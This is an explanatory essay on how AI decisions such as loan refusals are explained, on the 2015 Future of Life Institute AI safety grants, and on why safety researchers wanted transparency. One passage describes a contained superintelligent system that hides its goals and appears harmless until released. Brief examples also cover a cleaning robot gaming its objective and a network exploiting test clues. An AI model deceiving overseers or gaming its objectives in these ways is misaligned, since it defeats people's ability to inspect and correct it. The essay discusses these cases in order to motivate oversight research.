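# Explaining AI decisions to humans, and why early AI safety funders paid for it

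## What does it mean for an AI system to explain a decision?

To explain an AI decision is to tell a person why a system produced a particular output or took a particular action. Computer scientists worked on this problem in the 1980s, for the rule-based programs of that time, and returned to it in the 2010s. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, included this problem among the subjects of its first AI safety grants.

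The word "explain" can mean several things. Most of them apply to a refused loan, an example that much of the research uses.

### A refused loan

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. She asks a bank for a loan, and an automated system turns her down.

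The system is a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, not from rules that people wrote. The bank starts with records of past borrowers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs fit what those borrowers went on to do. The pieces of information the model takes in, here age, income and account balance, are called input features. The model turns an applicant's features, x, into a score, f(x). The bank sets a threshold t and lends only if f(x) is at least t.

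How hard the refusal is to explain depends on what happens between x and f(x). In the simplest models the score is little more than a weighted sum:

f(x) = w₁ × age + w₂ × income + w₃ × balance + a constant

Anyone who knows the weights can see how much each feature added to the sum. Real credit scoring has often worked in a similar way. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, has trained its credit models by logistic regression, which rests on such a sum, and gave interpretability as a reason. The features in these models include debt ratio and the number of late payments.

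A neural network works differently. It passes the features through many layers of small calculations, each using the results of the one before. Income mixes with age and balance early on, so no single number in the network represents the effect of income, and large networks contain billions of numbers. A model like this is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but either cannot see its inner workings or cannot follow them. Publishing a model removes only the secrecy. An applicant could follow a simple formula once the bank published it, but would not understand a large neural network's decision from the numbers inside it.

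### Four questions about one refusal

A rejected loan applicant will probably ask why the bank refused her. US lenders have had to answer that question since the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the legislative history in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, legislators expected applicants to benefit from hearing a specific reason, such as a recent change of job, instead of only that they had missed the lender's standards. The lender gives the applicant a short list of "principal reasons". *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) quotes examples from the regulation's sample form, including "length of employment" and "unable to verify income". Under the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment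 for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without saying whether hers was too short.

She may be asking something more specific, such as why the bank refused her and lent to her neighbour. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people's why-questions nearly always ask why one thing happened *rather than* another. What happened is the "fact", and the alternative is the "foil", which people often leave unspoken. The right answer depends on the foil. If she is asking why the bank refused her but lent to her neighbour, a man of her age and income, the answer may be her balance. If she is asking why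 the bank refused her now but approved her last year, the answer may be a payment she has missed since. Miller also cites user studies by Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who found that "why not" questions were common among people using software that adapts to its surroundings. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, however, hold that some why-questions have no foil, because people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity.

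Foils are easy to overlook in practice. The official US interpretation offers lenders two example methods for choosing the reasons for a refusal. One finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, and the other compares her with all applicants. Each method uses a different foil, so the two can give different reasons for the same refusal.

A third question is what would have changed the outcome. The usual answer is a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the standard example of a bank that refused you a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have lent at £45,000. The idea is to find the smallest change to the inputs that flips the decision, though the paper grants that several different changes may be more useful to a person than the smallest one. This doesn't require looking inside the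 model. In *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018), the explanation comes entirely from altering inputs and watching outputs. Sometimes even a much smaller request would not have helped. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), a study of "even if" explanations, includes a fictional applicant of 57 who asked for $14,318. The bank would have refused her even $1,397 because of her age.

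Finally, someone may ask how the system works in general. The applicant probably does not care much about this, but a regulator looking for discrimination does. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use a loan to distinguish local explanations, which cover why the bank rejected one application, from global ones, which cover the patterns that hold across the model. A global explanation might show that balance usually outweighs income without telling the applicant why she was rejected, since income may have outweighed balance in her case.

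Miller also finds that explanations are selective and social. People hardly ever want the complete cause of an event and expect one or two causes picked from very many. The explainer fits the answer to what the listener seems to know already. So for Miller, a printout of everything that led to the score would not explain the refusal to the applicant. His evidence is about how people explain things to one another. He argues that people will want the same from software, which is a reasonable inference but goes beyond that evidence.

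### Transparency, justification and verification

The selection of causes can also be abused, because whoever selects them can pick the convenient ones. This is the main reason to distinguish explanation from some closely related ideas.

Transparency is the degree to which people can inspect and follow how a system works. Lipton distinguishes three kinds. A person might be able to hold the whole model in mind, give each of its parts a plain meaning, or understand how it was trained. A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. Transparency helps with explaining decisions, but a bank can explain a decision without it, as in the counterfactual case.

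A justification gives a good reason for a decision, but not necessarily the real one. Suppose the applicant's income is low for the amount she wants, and the bank gives that as its reason for refusing her. The reason is sensible, but it isn't the explanation if her score actually depended on her postcode. Lipton points to hiring and college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination, and warns that people could end up building software that does the same. Miller notes, without much alarm, that a system meant to win trust might do better with a convincing explanation than with the most likely one.

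Some lawyers would rather have the justification. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, argues that a person who wants to contest a decision needs arguments she can attack, and that an account of the model's internals does not provide them. That seems right for an appeal, but a justification does much less to discourage discrimination, because a lender who only has to give a respectable reason can usually find one.

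Doshi-Velez and Kim treat explanation as a means of verification, which is checking that a system meets some requirement, such as not discriminating. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so testing alone is incomplete. If the system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether that reasoning is sound. Doshi-Velez and Kim do not think every system needs this. Sorting mail by postal code, for example, is well enough studied, or harmless enough, to do without explanations. The check also works only if the explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning. People ask for explanations partly to find bad decisions, so an explanation can be good even when the decision is not.

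The bank can get an explanation out of a trained model in two broad ways. It can use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read and follow, like a short weighted sum. Or it can train whatever model predicts best and then apply a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation. One common form is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one output. The post-hoc route lets the bank keep its complex model, but the explanation may not match what the model did.

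### Three tests that come apart

An explanation can succeed or fail on at least three criteria: whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output; whether the person understands it; and whether it improves what the person does next.

Measures of an explanation's faithfulness can disagree. One common measure keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Another removes those features and checks whether the output changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. If either of two facts would have been enough to reject an application, an explanation that names one of them does well on the first measure but badly on the second, because the unnamed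 fact still leads to rejection. The paper concludes that the word "faithful" leaves open how to measure it, and that whoever measures it has to defend their choice of measure for the use at hand.

An explanation can be faithful and still confuse people. The US rules explicitly allow this. The CFPB says a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if that was a real reason for its decision, even if the applicant cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

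An explanation can be correct and easy to understand, yet following it may not get the applicant approved. Suppose the bank tells her that her balance is too low and suggests raising it to $14,000. The model would approve a 32-year-old with her current income and that balance. She finds a way to earn $55,000, saves $5,000 a year and comes back two years later with the $14,000. But she is now 34 and her income has changed, so the model may refuse her again.

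The explanation was accurate, but it described a single point, and she came back at a different one. Günther and colleagues identify two assumptions she had made. The first was that if x* is the recommended set of features, f stays at or above t however far her balance or income rises beyond its value in x*. The second was that the approval would survive modest changes in her other features, such as being two years older. A simple model may well satisfy both assumptions. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is popular for this kind of data, can violate them, and she can't tell which kind of model the bank uses. Günther and colleagues propose making the bank state the limits of its explanation in an "explanation card". In one example, built on German credit data, the card advises an applicant to raise her savings to 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that any larger sum will also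 do provided she opens no checking account, and warns that changing jobs could undo the approval.

A list of reasons can fail people in a similar way. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a credit applicant with four problems on her record. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to her risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. An attribution method that a US bank's researchers proposed for notices listing such reasons assigns 2 points to each of the first two problems, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either of the first two would lower her score by the full 4 points. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

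*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) measured how often something close to this happens when language models (programs trained to produce text) explain refusals made by fixed rules. In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone bars them. The language model mentions only the assets, so the family reduces them, reapplies and is refused again. The study covered 20 language models and seven sets of rules, taken from software access control and US benefit programmes. Among 17,859 explanations of refusals that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% named nothing that the person could change to reverse the decision. The strongest models did much better, naming a change that would work in 92 to 99% of refusals with several reasons, though their average fell to 84% where there were four or more.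 The study checked explanations against the rules, without real applicants, and its results slightly overstate how useful the explanations are, because one passes if *any* change to the facts it names would work. The results still show that when several independent reasons apply, checking whether a stated reason is true reveals almost nothing about whether acting on it will help.

### What "interpretability" is for

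In 2016, Lipton complained that researchers had not said what they wanted from interpretability. Papers called one model more interpretable than another without defining the word, and their motives differed. Some researchers wanted grounds for trusting a model. Others wanted to learn about causes in the world, to know whether the model would hold up in new conditions, to give a human decision-maker more information, or to check for fairness. A method can serve one of these aims and be useless for another. For example, learning that one applicant needed another $10,000 doesn't help a bank's risk manager who wants to know whether the model will still work in a recession. Lipton asked researchers to define interpretability whenever they made claims about it. He also asked anyone offering post-hoc explanations to state an objective and show evidence of meeting it.

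The vocabulary has not settled since. Miller uses "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) credited Lipton with a scheme that puts explainability at the top, and later added a note admitting that this was a misreading, because his umbrella term is interpretability. It is clearer to use "explainability" for a system's capacity to have its decisions explained to people, and "interpretability" for the study of how a model works inside, usually for researchers' benefit.

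Doshi-Velez and Kim thought too much of the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it" as evidence, and they proposed three levels of testing. The most demanding puts real users on a real task. For example, an experimenter could give lawyers the explanations in actual loan discrimination cases and measure whether they catch more of the discrimination, with explanations written by people as the baseline. A less demanding level uses lay people and simplified tasks. The experimenter shows someone an explanation and an input and asks what the model will output, or what would have to change for the output to be different. The least demanding level involves no people and scores a proxy, such as how few features a model uses. They thought this was defensible mainly once experiments with people had shown that the proxy tracks how well explanations work for them.

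They also asked that the test match the claim. The study of "even if" explanations showed people two versions of a bank's feedback and asked which was more useful to the customer. That is a fair test of preference, but people can sincerely prefer an explanation that leaves them no better off. Testing whether the customer would go on to do anything better requires experiments in which people make decisions with the explanation in front of them.

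## How much of the first AI safety grants went to explanation?

About 3% of the money went to explanation. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute recommended $200,000 for the one project devoted wholly to the subject, out of a first round of roughly $7 million. The Institute still featured the project prominently in its announcement, and one of the two funders cited it as an example of research it found particularly promising.

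### From a conference to 37 awards

The programme grew out of a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", which the Future of Life Institute organised in Puerto Rico in January 2015. That month the Institute also issued an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Their agreement persuaded Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to commit $10 million to the research, according to the Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

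The Institute then asked researchers for proposals. The fullest account of what followed is GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), in which the second funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, explained its part. The charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had set up the project. The call for proposals offered about $6 million of Musk's money for work lasting up to three years. Individuals and small teams could apply for project grants, and separate grants were available to found centres on policy and forecasting.

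Open Philanthropy followed the process closely in case good proposals went unfunded. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, and the organisation concluded that $6 million would mean rejecting a number of promising ones. Around May it told the Institute to expect at least $1 million more. After sending people to the review panel's meeting in late June, it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest.

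Open Philanthropy valued the grant partly for the extra research and partly for its effect on the field. The call for proposals was the first formal one in AI safety, and the first to explicitly seek out mainstream academics. Open Philanthropy wanted those academics to feel that applying had been worth their time, and it worried that rejecting good proposals would discourage talented people from working on the subject. The extra money also solved a practical problem. Musk's gift had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years, and the Institute would have struggled to spend all of it if it funded any projects lasting only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that the research might not help with AI safety, a risk it thought came with such a young field.

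The Institute picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants, about one in eight. It announced them on 1 July 2015, the date on the copy of the announcement in Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*.

The Future of Life Institute has published three totals. The $11 million in the announcement's title is for the whole programme, and combines Musk's $10 million with Open Philanthropy's contribution. The announcement puts the first round at "about $7 million", which fits $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. Musk's other $4 million was held back for whichever areas looked most promising later. A later page, the Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million for the same 37 recipients and doesn't explain the difference. A few grants may have shrunk or fallen through between the announcement, which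 described planned awards, and the later page, which describes money actually awarded, but this is only a guess. Explanation's share is about 3% of either first-round total.

### One grant of $200,000

Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University led the project on explanation. The Future of Life Institute's grant record, *Explanations for Complex AI Systems*, lists a recommended amount of $200,000. The project concerned machines that sense their surroundings, compute and act on people's behalf, such as autopilots, medical assistants and service robots. Veloso argued that such machines must be able to explain their actions, recommendations and inferences for them to be safe and for people to accept and trust them. Explanation contributes to safety because a person who can ask a robot why it did something is in a position to correct it.

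Veloso proposed to specify formally what an explanation should contain, and to generate explanations from a robot's own timestamped logs of what its sensors detect and what it does. Her method would search those logs for answers to people's questions about the robot's performance and its choice of actions. The robot's behaviour architecture, the designed structure that governs what it can do, would narrow down the possible answers. The method would also have to allow for the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings, different kinds of sensor data and several reasoning programs working together. She planned to work with CoBots, a type of mobile service robot, and quadrotors, drones with four rotors.

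Explaining a robot's behaviour differs from explaining a refused loan. Engineers design a robot's behaviour architecture, so an explanation can refer to parts that already have a meaning for people, unlike the numbers inside a neural network. Veloso placed her project in an older line of work that included automated theorem provers, programs that can display the rules behind each inference. She expected the explanations to improve people's understanding and make the robots safer, but she named no test for either in her abstract.

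Veloso's $200,000 grant was 2.9% of the round if the total was $7 million, or 3.1% if it was $6.5 million. The largest grant, $1,500,000, went to Nick Bostrom of Oxford University for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. It was 7.5 times the size of Veloso's and more than a fifth of the round.

The 36 awards other than the centre averaged roughly $150,000, so Veloso's was above average even though it looks small beside the centre's. The Institute had also pressed applicants to keep their budgets down, so the size of a grant is weak evidence of how much the reviewers valued the work. In an email that GiveWell quotes, the Institute told applicants to expect a much higher success rate for projects costing $250,000 than for those costing $500,000, and a still higher rate at $100,000.

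Explanation was much more visible in the announcement than in the budget. The Future of Life Institute picked out six items, covering eight of the 37 projects, and Veloso's was one of them. The others were:

- three projects on learning what people prefer by watching their behaviour
- work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values
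- a study of AI's economic effects
- a project on human control of AI-driven weapons
- the new policy centre

The announcement also quoted Veloso, who said she was glad of the chance to work on "increasing the transparency of AI robotic systems". Her standing may explain some of this attention. The announcement quoted three grant winners, all current or former presidents of major AI organisations. The Institute was trying to show that established researchers took AI safety seriously, and quoting Veloso would have helped with that whatever her topic.

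### Was explanation a stated priority?

Together with the call for proposals, the Institute published a document on research priorities. In its later journal version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divide the computer science into four areas:

- **Verification**: proving mathematically that a system has the properties its designers want ("Did I build the system right?")
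- **Validity**: making sure that a system does not behave badly even though it meets its formal requirements ("Did I build the right system?")
- **Security**: stopping unauthorised people from manipulating it
- **Control**: keeping meaningful human control once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

The long-term half of the document has the same four headings, and none of them is explanation. The word "transparency" occurs once, in a question about how to encourage transparency and public discussion on autonomous weapons.

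Explanation could have gone under at least two of these headings. To illustrate validity, Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do very well by dumping its dirt onto the floor and cleaning it up again and again. An owner who asked the robot why it kept emptying its container, and got a faithful answer, would soon find the mistake in the instructions. Veloso's plan to let people question robots and then correct them fits just as easily under control.

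Russell and colleagues looked to other methods. For verification, they wanted mathematical guarantees like those programmers had recently achieved for a complete operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer). For control, they suggested studying how an automated vehicle should hand over to a human driver. They recognized that a proof can only show that a system meets its specification. Nobody can prove that the specification is good, because "beneficial" has no formal definition to check it against. Doshi-Velez and Kim later proposed explanation for much the same problem, that people cannot write down everything they want from a system. The 2015 priorities identify the problem but do not connect it to explanation.

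The omission did not rule explanation out, because Russell and colleagues present their topics as examples and warn that the list is not exhaustive. The programme's boundaries were loose enough that some applicants complained to Open Philanthropy that they could not tell what kinds of research were eligible.

The Institute also drew up a much longer list for possible applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. It has the same four headings, but transparency comes up several times under them. A passage on ethics includes a warning that people may not be able to inspect a system that has learned its values from human behaviour. Another includes a question from a 2013 article by Luke Muehlhauser, then at MIRI, about how well transparency to human inspection "scales" across different designs.

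The survey emphasizes transparency most in its discussion of security. It describes a scenario in which people have built a superintelligent system with goals alien to their own and locked it in a secure container. Eventually they will want to use it. The system can foresee this, so it has a reason to appear harmless until they let it act, and it may have disguised itself before anyone inspects it. A good container does not solve this problem, and people would need enough insight into the system's thinking to catch the moment when it first thinks of deceiving them. The survey therefore rates transparency as important, "perhaps even more so than containment per se".

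That is a much stronger endorsement than anything in the shorter document, but it supports a different kind of research from Veloso's. Her robots would answer questions from the people they served, and nothing in her proposal suggests that they might lie. In the survey's scenario, the system's account of itself can't be trusted, so the question is whether researchers could read its beliefs and goals "from the outside". That problem is closer to interpretability than to explanation, and a researcher could make great progress on it without making any on Veloso's.

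Open Philanthropy came closest to naming explanation itself as a priority. Its account of the grant listed some research directions that it found particularly promising, "though with low confidence". They included robustness to changes of context, calibration of uncertainty, general forecasting, and "transparency and meta-reasoning" (meta-reasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning). Veloso's project was the example of this last direction. GiveWell explains that as AI systems become more capable, people may no longer be able to follow how they reach their outputs. Checking a system's reasoning could become more important as society relies on it more, yet researchers trying to make AI more capable may not give this any priority. Open Philanthropy did not say which of the 37 awards depended on its money, so it is unclear whether Veloso's did.

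Explanation was therefore a priority for one of the funders, and the review panel thought at least one proposal on it deserved support. The Institute had not asked applicants to work on explanation.

### Neighbouring projects

The 3% figure is a minimum because it counts only Veloso's project. "Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation", by Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was the closest to a second grant for explanation. It would count on its title alone, but neither its public summary nor its technical abstract mentions explaining anything. GiveWell also uses it as the example for robustness to changes of context, not for transparency.

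Dietterich's project was about "unknown unknowns", the aspects of the world that a system's designers have not anticipated. He wanted systems to detect these, then act cautiously and ask people for help. For systems that make predictions, he planned to build on conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, and to add scores that flag unusual inputs. Systems that act would pursue their goals only after making sure they would avoid unsafe outcomes.

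Another award went to a project on predicting when an image-recognition network will fail. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, image changes too small for a person to see could sharply increase such a network's error rate. The project aimed to estimate how far a new image was from the kind of data on which the trained network worked well, and to turn that distance into a measure of confidence. A robot could use this measure to avoid a dangerous manoeuvre when the network had probably misread the scene. The project also sought to explain why training such networks succeeds, but that would be a theory for researchers and would not explain why a network had given a particular output.

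At least two more of the 37 projects dealt with the same weakness. One was based on the observation that "I don't know" is often a safe and appropriate answer, and that existing methods tend to be most overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The other included checks to detect when a running system's assumptions no longer hold and to trigger a fallback. So the 2015 round paid for more work on systems that detect when they are likely to fail than on systems that give reasons.

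The two abilities are easy to confuse because both help a person decide whether to rely on an output. A bank's model with a good warning system might flag an applicant as unlike anyone in its records and pass her file to a loan officer. That could well prevent a bad decision, but it would not tell the applicant why the model had scored her as it did. The warning system also would not help if the model gave her a high-confidence score based on her postcode.

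For his project, Paul Christiano proposed that a system should act as its human operator would have wanted if the operator had been involved. One of the two problems he set out to solve was how an operator could provide meaningful oversight in areas too complex for an unaided person to reason about. Explanations are one obvious form of aid, though he did not specify any kind of aid in his summary.

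Open Philanthropy thought that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was "somewhat under-represented" among the round's winners. It suspected that pressure on budgets had led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw, although it had not been able to ask them. If so, the competition's rules may have deprived the programme of some research on the systems that are hardest to explain.

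### A workshop in 2016 and a new map in 2017

Within a year of the awards, an AI safety event, the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, gave the first of its four weeks to transparency. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, rather than the Future of Life Institute, hosted it in Berkeley from 27 May to 17 June 2016. The organisers chose transparency because many approaches to making AI robust depend on it. They reasoned that people have more trouble anticipating a system's behaviour and correcting its errors when they cannot understand its internal states and reasoning. They also saw "striking advances" in communicating the internals of some machine learning systems, and wanted to find out how transparent AI could become without losing capability.

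Small groups discussed this question at the weekend workshop on 28 and 29 May, where Dietterich spoke on "Issues Concerning AI Transparency". The day before, his Oregon State colleague Alan Fern had given a talk called "Toward Recognizing and Explaining Uncertainty". MIRI listed Dietterich's grant, but not Veloso's, among the week's relevant topics, and Veloso is not listed as a speaker. The people who met in Berkeley to discuss transparency were mostly interested in whether developers and overseers could understand a system, and less in whether its users could.

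By January 2017 the Future of Life Institute had a much more detailed map of the field, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*. Richard Mallah, who had also contributed to the 2015 priorities, wrote it for the Beneficial AI 2017 conference. The main headings had hardly changed since 2015, though Mallah added one on mathematical and philosophical foundations and changed "validity" to "validation". Transparency still had no main heading, but the oversight part of the control section now included a group of seven entries called "monitoring".

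Several of these entries cover explanations that a loan applicant might receive. The entry on black-box interpretability includes reporting which input features mattered most to a decision and how different inputs would have changed it. The entry on transparency covers systems that people can inspect, and its methods include listing an agent's most likely next actions and generating narrative explanations of its decisions. An entry on audit trails proposes detailed logs like an aircraft's flight recorder, which are close to the raw material of Veloso's project. Another covers separating causes from correlations in a system's account of events.

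Mallah also raised problems that the 2015 documents had not. One is how much to report, since an operator needs enough information to judge a decision but can easily get too much. He suggested that a system might report more when the stakes or its uncertainty were high, and he asked when an understandable report would be worth a loss of accuracy in the decisions. Another is that transparency can be abused, because people who can see how a system explains itself may learn to game the explanation.

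Some of this growth only reflects greater length. Mallah set out to cover the whole field, while the 2015 document offered examples, so nearly every topic gained entries. But the change still mattered for anyone seeking support. In 2015, a researcher with a method for explaining a black box would have had to argue that it belonged under validity or control. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute had an entry specifically for that work, with references to existing methods.

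## Why was explanation thought necessary for safety?

Writers on AI safety gave five main reasons for wanting systems that people could question or inspect. Testing alone cannot show that a system is safe enough. People cannot correct a mistake until they find it. Users need to know when to rely on a system. A very capable system might conceal what it is pursuing. People harmed by a decision need someone to answer for it. Most of these reasons show that explanation is useful, but not that it is necessary for safety. Several are really arguments for inspection by experts, which a loan applicant or a robot's owner might never see.

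### What testing cannot show

Luke Muehlhauser set out the argument about testing in 2013, in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He called it a common view and had doubts about parts of it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Testing a system as a black box gives people some confidence that it will behave as intended.
2. In safety-critical work, some confidence is not enough, because a failure can kill people and nobody may be able to undo it.
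3. If people can see how a system works, they have additional ways to check it.
4. So people should build safety-critical systems that they can inspect.

How much confidence testing gives is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a system fails on any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely. Setting the chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the run leaves plausible:

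(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a simple formula to surgeons: if a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a particular complication can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below 1%. Testers need about 3 million trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a failure rate is below one in a million. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in all.

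Whether 3 million test cases is a lot depends on the system. A bank could run that many old applications through a scoring model fairly quickly, although it would also need to know the right answer for each. Flight software is much harder to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight be one in a billion. A system that just met this standard would fail about once every 10 billion hours. Testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

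The method is impractical even if programmers fix bugs as they find them. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Computers have become much faster since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited a similar warning they had written two decades earlier and noted that engineers could now simulate very long tests. But engineers then have to trust both the simulation and the program that marks each output right or wrong.

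The 3/n bound also holds only under the conditions of the trials. Butler and Finelli assumed that the chance of failure stays constant across inputs, and pointed out that the problem gets harder if it doesn't. For example, a bank that tests its model on borrowers from prosperous years learns little about how the model will perform in a recession.

Trials can even share a flaw that hides the failure. In his Berkeley workshop talk, *Issues Concerning AI Transparency*, Dietterich (2016) warned about "tells", accidental clues in a test that an AI system exploits. One example was the "tank in the trees", an old and possibly invented story about a neural network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs. It had actually learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographers had taken the pictures with tanks in different weather from the pictures without them. An accurate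 explanation of one output could have exposed the mistake by showing that the network relied on the sky, whereas three million more photographs from the same two days would not have.

This is the best argument for using explanation to supplement testing, and the safety engineers quoted in Muehlhauser's article for MIRI had a similar argument in mind. Fox and Das wanted designers to ask of their systems both "do they work?" and "do they work for good reasons?" Nusser wrote that experts in safety-related fields distrust even very accurate neural networks, because nobody can prove that the networks will perform well on every possible input.

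### How much is inspection worth?

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how evidence from inspection could be combined with evidence from testing. Suppose a system has to respond to 10,000 demands in its lifetime, and its owners want to be 90% sure that it never fails dangerously. They could try to show that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands, which by the 3/n rule takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Or they could use detailed analysis or proof to become 90% confident that the software contains no dangerous faults, which gives at least the same assurance however many demands the system faces.

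The two kinds of evidence also strengthen each other. Let P be the probability, before any testing, that the software has no dangerous faults. If it does have faults, let q be its chance of failing on each demand. After t demands without a failure, the chance of getting through another t is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)²ᵗ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵗ]

Nobody knows q, so a cautious engineer uses whatever value makes the result worst. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a safety system in a fleet of cars that has run for a year without failing. The chance of another year without failure is above 80% if P is 50%, and above 95% if P is 90%. But if P is zero, the formula guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the system is then almost certain to fail in the coming year.

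So inspection can be very useful, but this calculation helps only if experts can seriously claim that a system might have no dangerous faults. Strigini and Povyakalo expect such claims about inherently simple products. It is hard to imagine anyone making one about a neural network that scores borrowers or recognises pedestrians, since such networks routinely make mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that even for ordinary software, engineers had not kept records of how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

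Muehlhauser recognised much of this difficulty. He quotes two engineers, Rodvold and Kurd, on how little developers can learn from the numbers inside a neural network. Many of the most powerful AI methods were among the least transparent. He also doubted that more transparent methods would stay transparent as they grew. People may be able to follow a system of 200 logical rules, but it is much less clear that they could follow one of 100,000. Some of a system's apparent transparency may also come from a good interface for inspecting it, rather than from the system itself.

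Even so, he thought the common view suggested that funders could put a disproportionate share of research money into transparent methods and into techniques for making opaque ones easier to inspect. This would make sense if transparency made safe systems more likely and researchers would otherwise do too little work on it, even if transparency weren't strictly necessary.

The argument about testing therefore supports inspection as a second source of evidence, especially where even very rare failures are unacceptable. Tests alone are enough for a mail sorter that can misread one envelope in a thousand. Engineers and regulators are mostly the ones who need the evidence from inspection. A user who reads an explanation of a single decision learns something about that decision and may happen to notice a sign of a wider problem, but she can't draw conclusions about millions of other decisions.

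### Finding a mistake and correcting it

Veloso argues for robots that people can question and then correct. Her argument starts from a different premise, that people can correct only the errors they can find. In her project summary for the Future of Life Institute, she treats explanation as a requirement for safety.

Correcting an error takes several steps, and explanation matters more for some than for others. Suppose a service robot delivers a parcel to the wrong office. The person in that office will notice without an explanation and can send the robot away. But she can't tell whether it misread the door number, used an old map or misheard its instructions. To prevent the same error, she or the robot's engineers will need some account of what happened inside the robot.

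Other errors don't show up in the outcome. A wrong approval eventually leads to a missed payment, but a bank that refuses a good borrower never finds out that she would have repaid. A faithful explanation may then be one of the few signs that anything is wrong, for example if it names a debt that she paid off years ago. I think Veloso's argument is strongest in cases like this, though her robots rarely face them.

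Engineers can also find errors without explanations. Dietterich proposed that they define the outcomes they want to avoid and then use AI search methods to look for likely paths to those outcomes. This could reveal a fault before the system has harmed anyone.

Engineers also have to fix an error after finding its cause, and Dietterich asked whether they could do so easily and without introducing new faults. He sketched a system in which the user edits the explanation, perhaps by deleting a feature that should not have counted, and the trained model changes to match. But the explanation only approximates the model, so translating the edit into a change in the model is approximate too. The user might delete "postcode" from the explanation and the model might still rely on it almost as much as before. Veloso had an easier task, because engineers design a robot's behaviour architecture in parts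 that they can replace.

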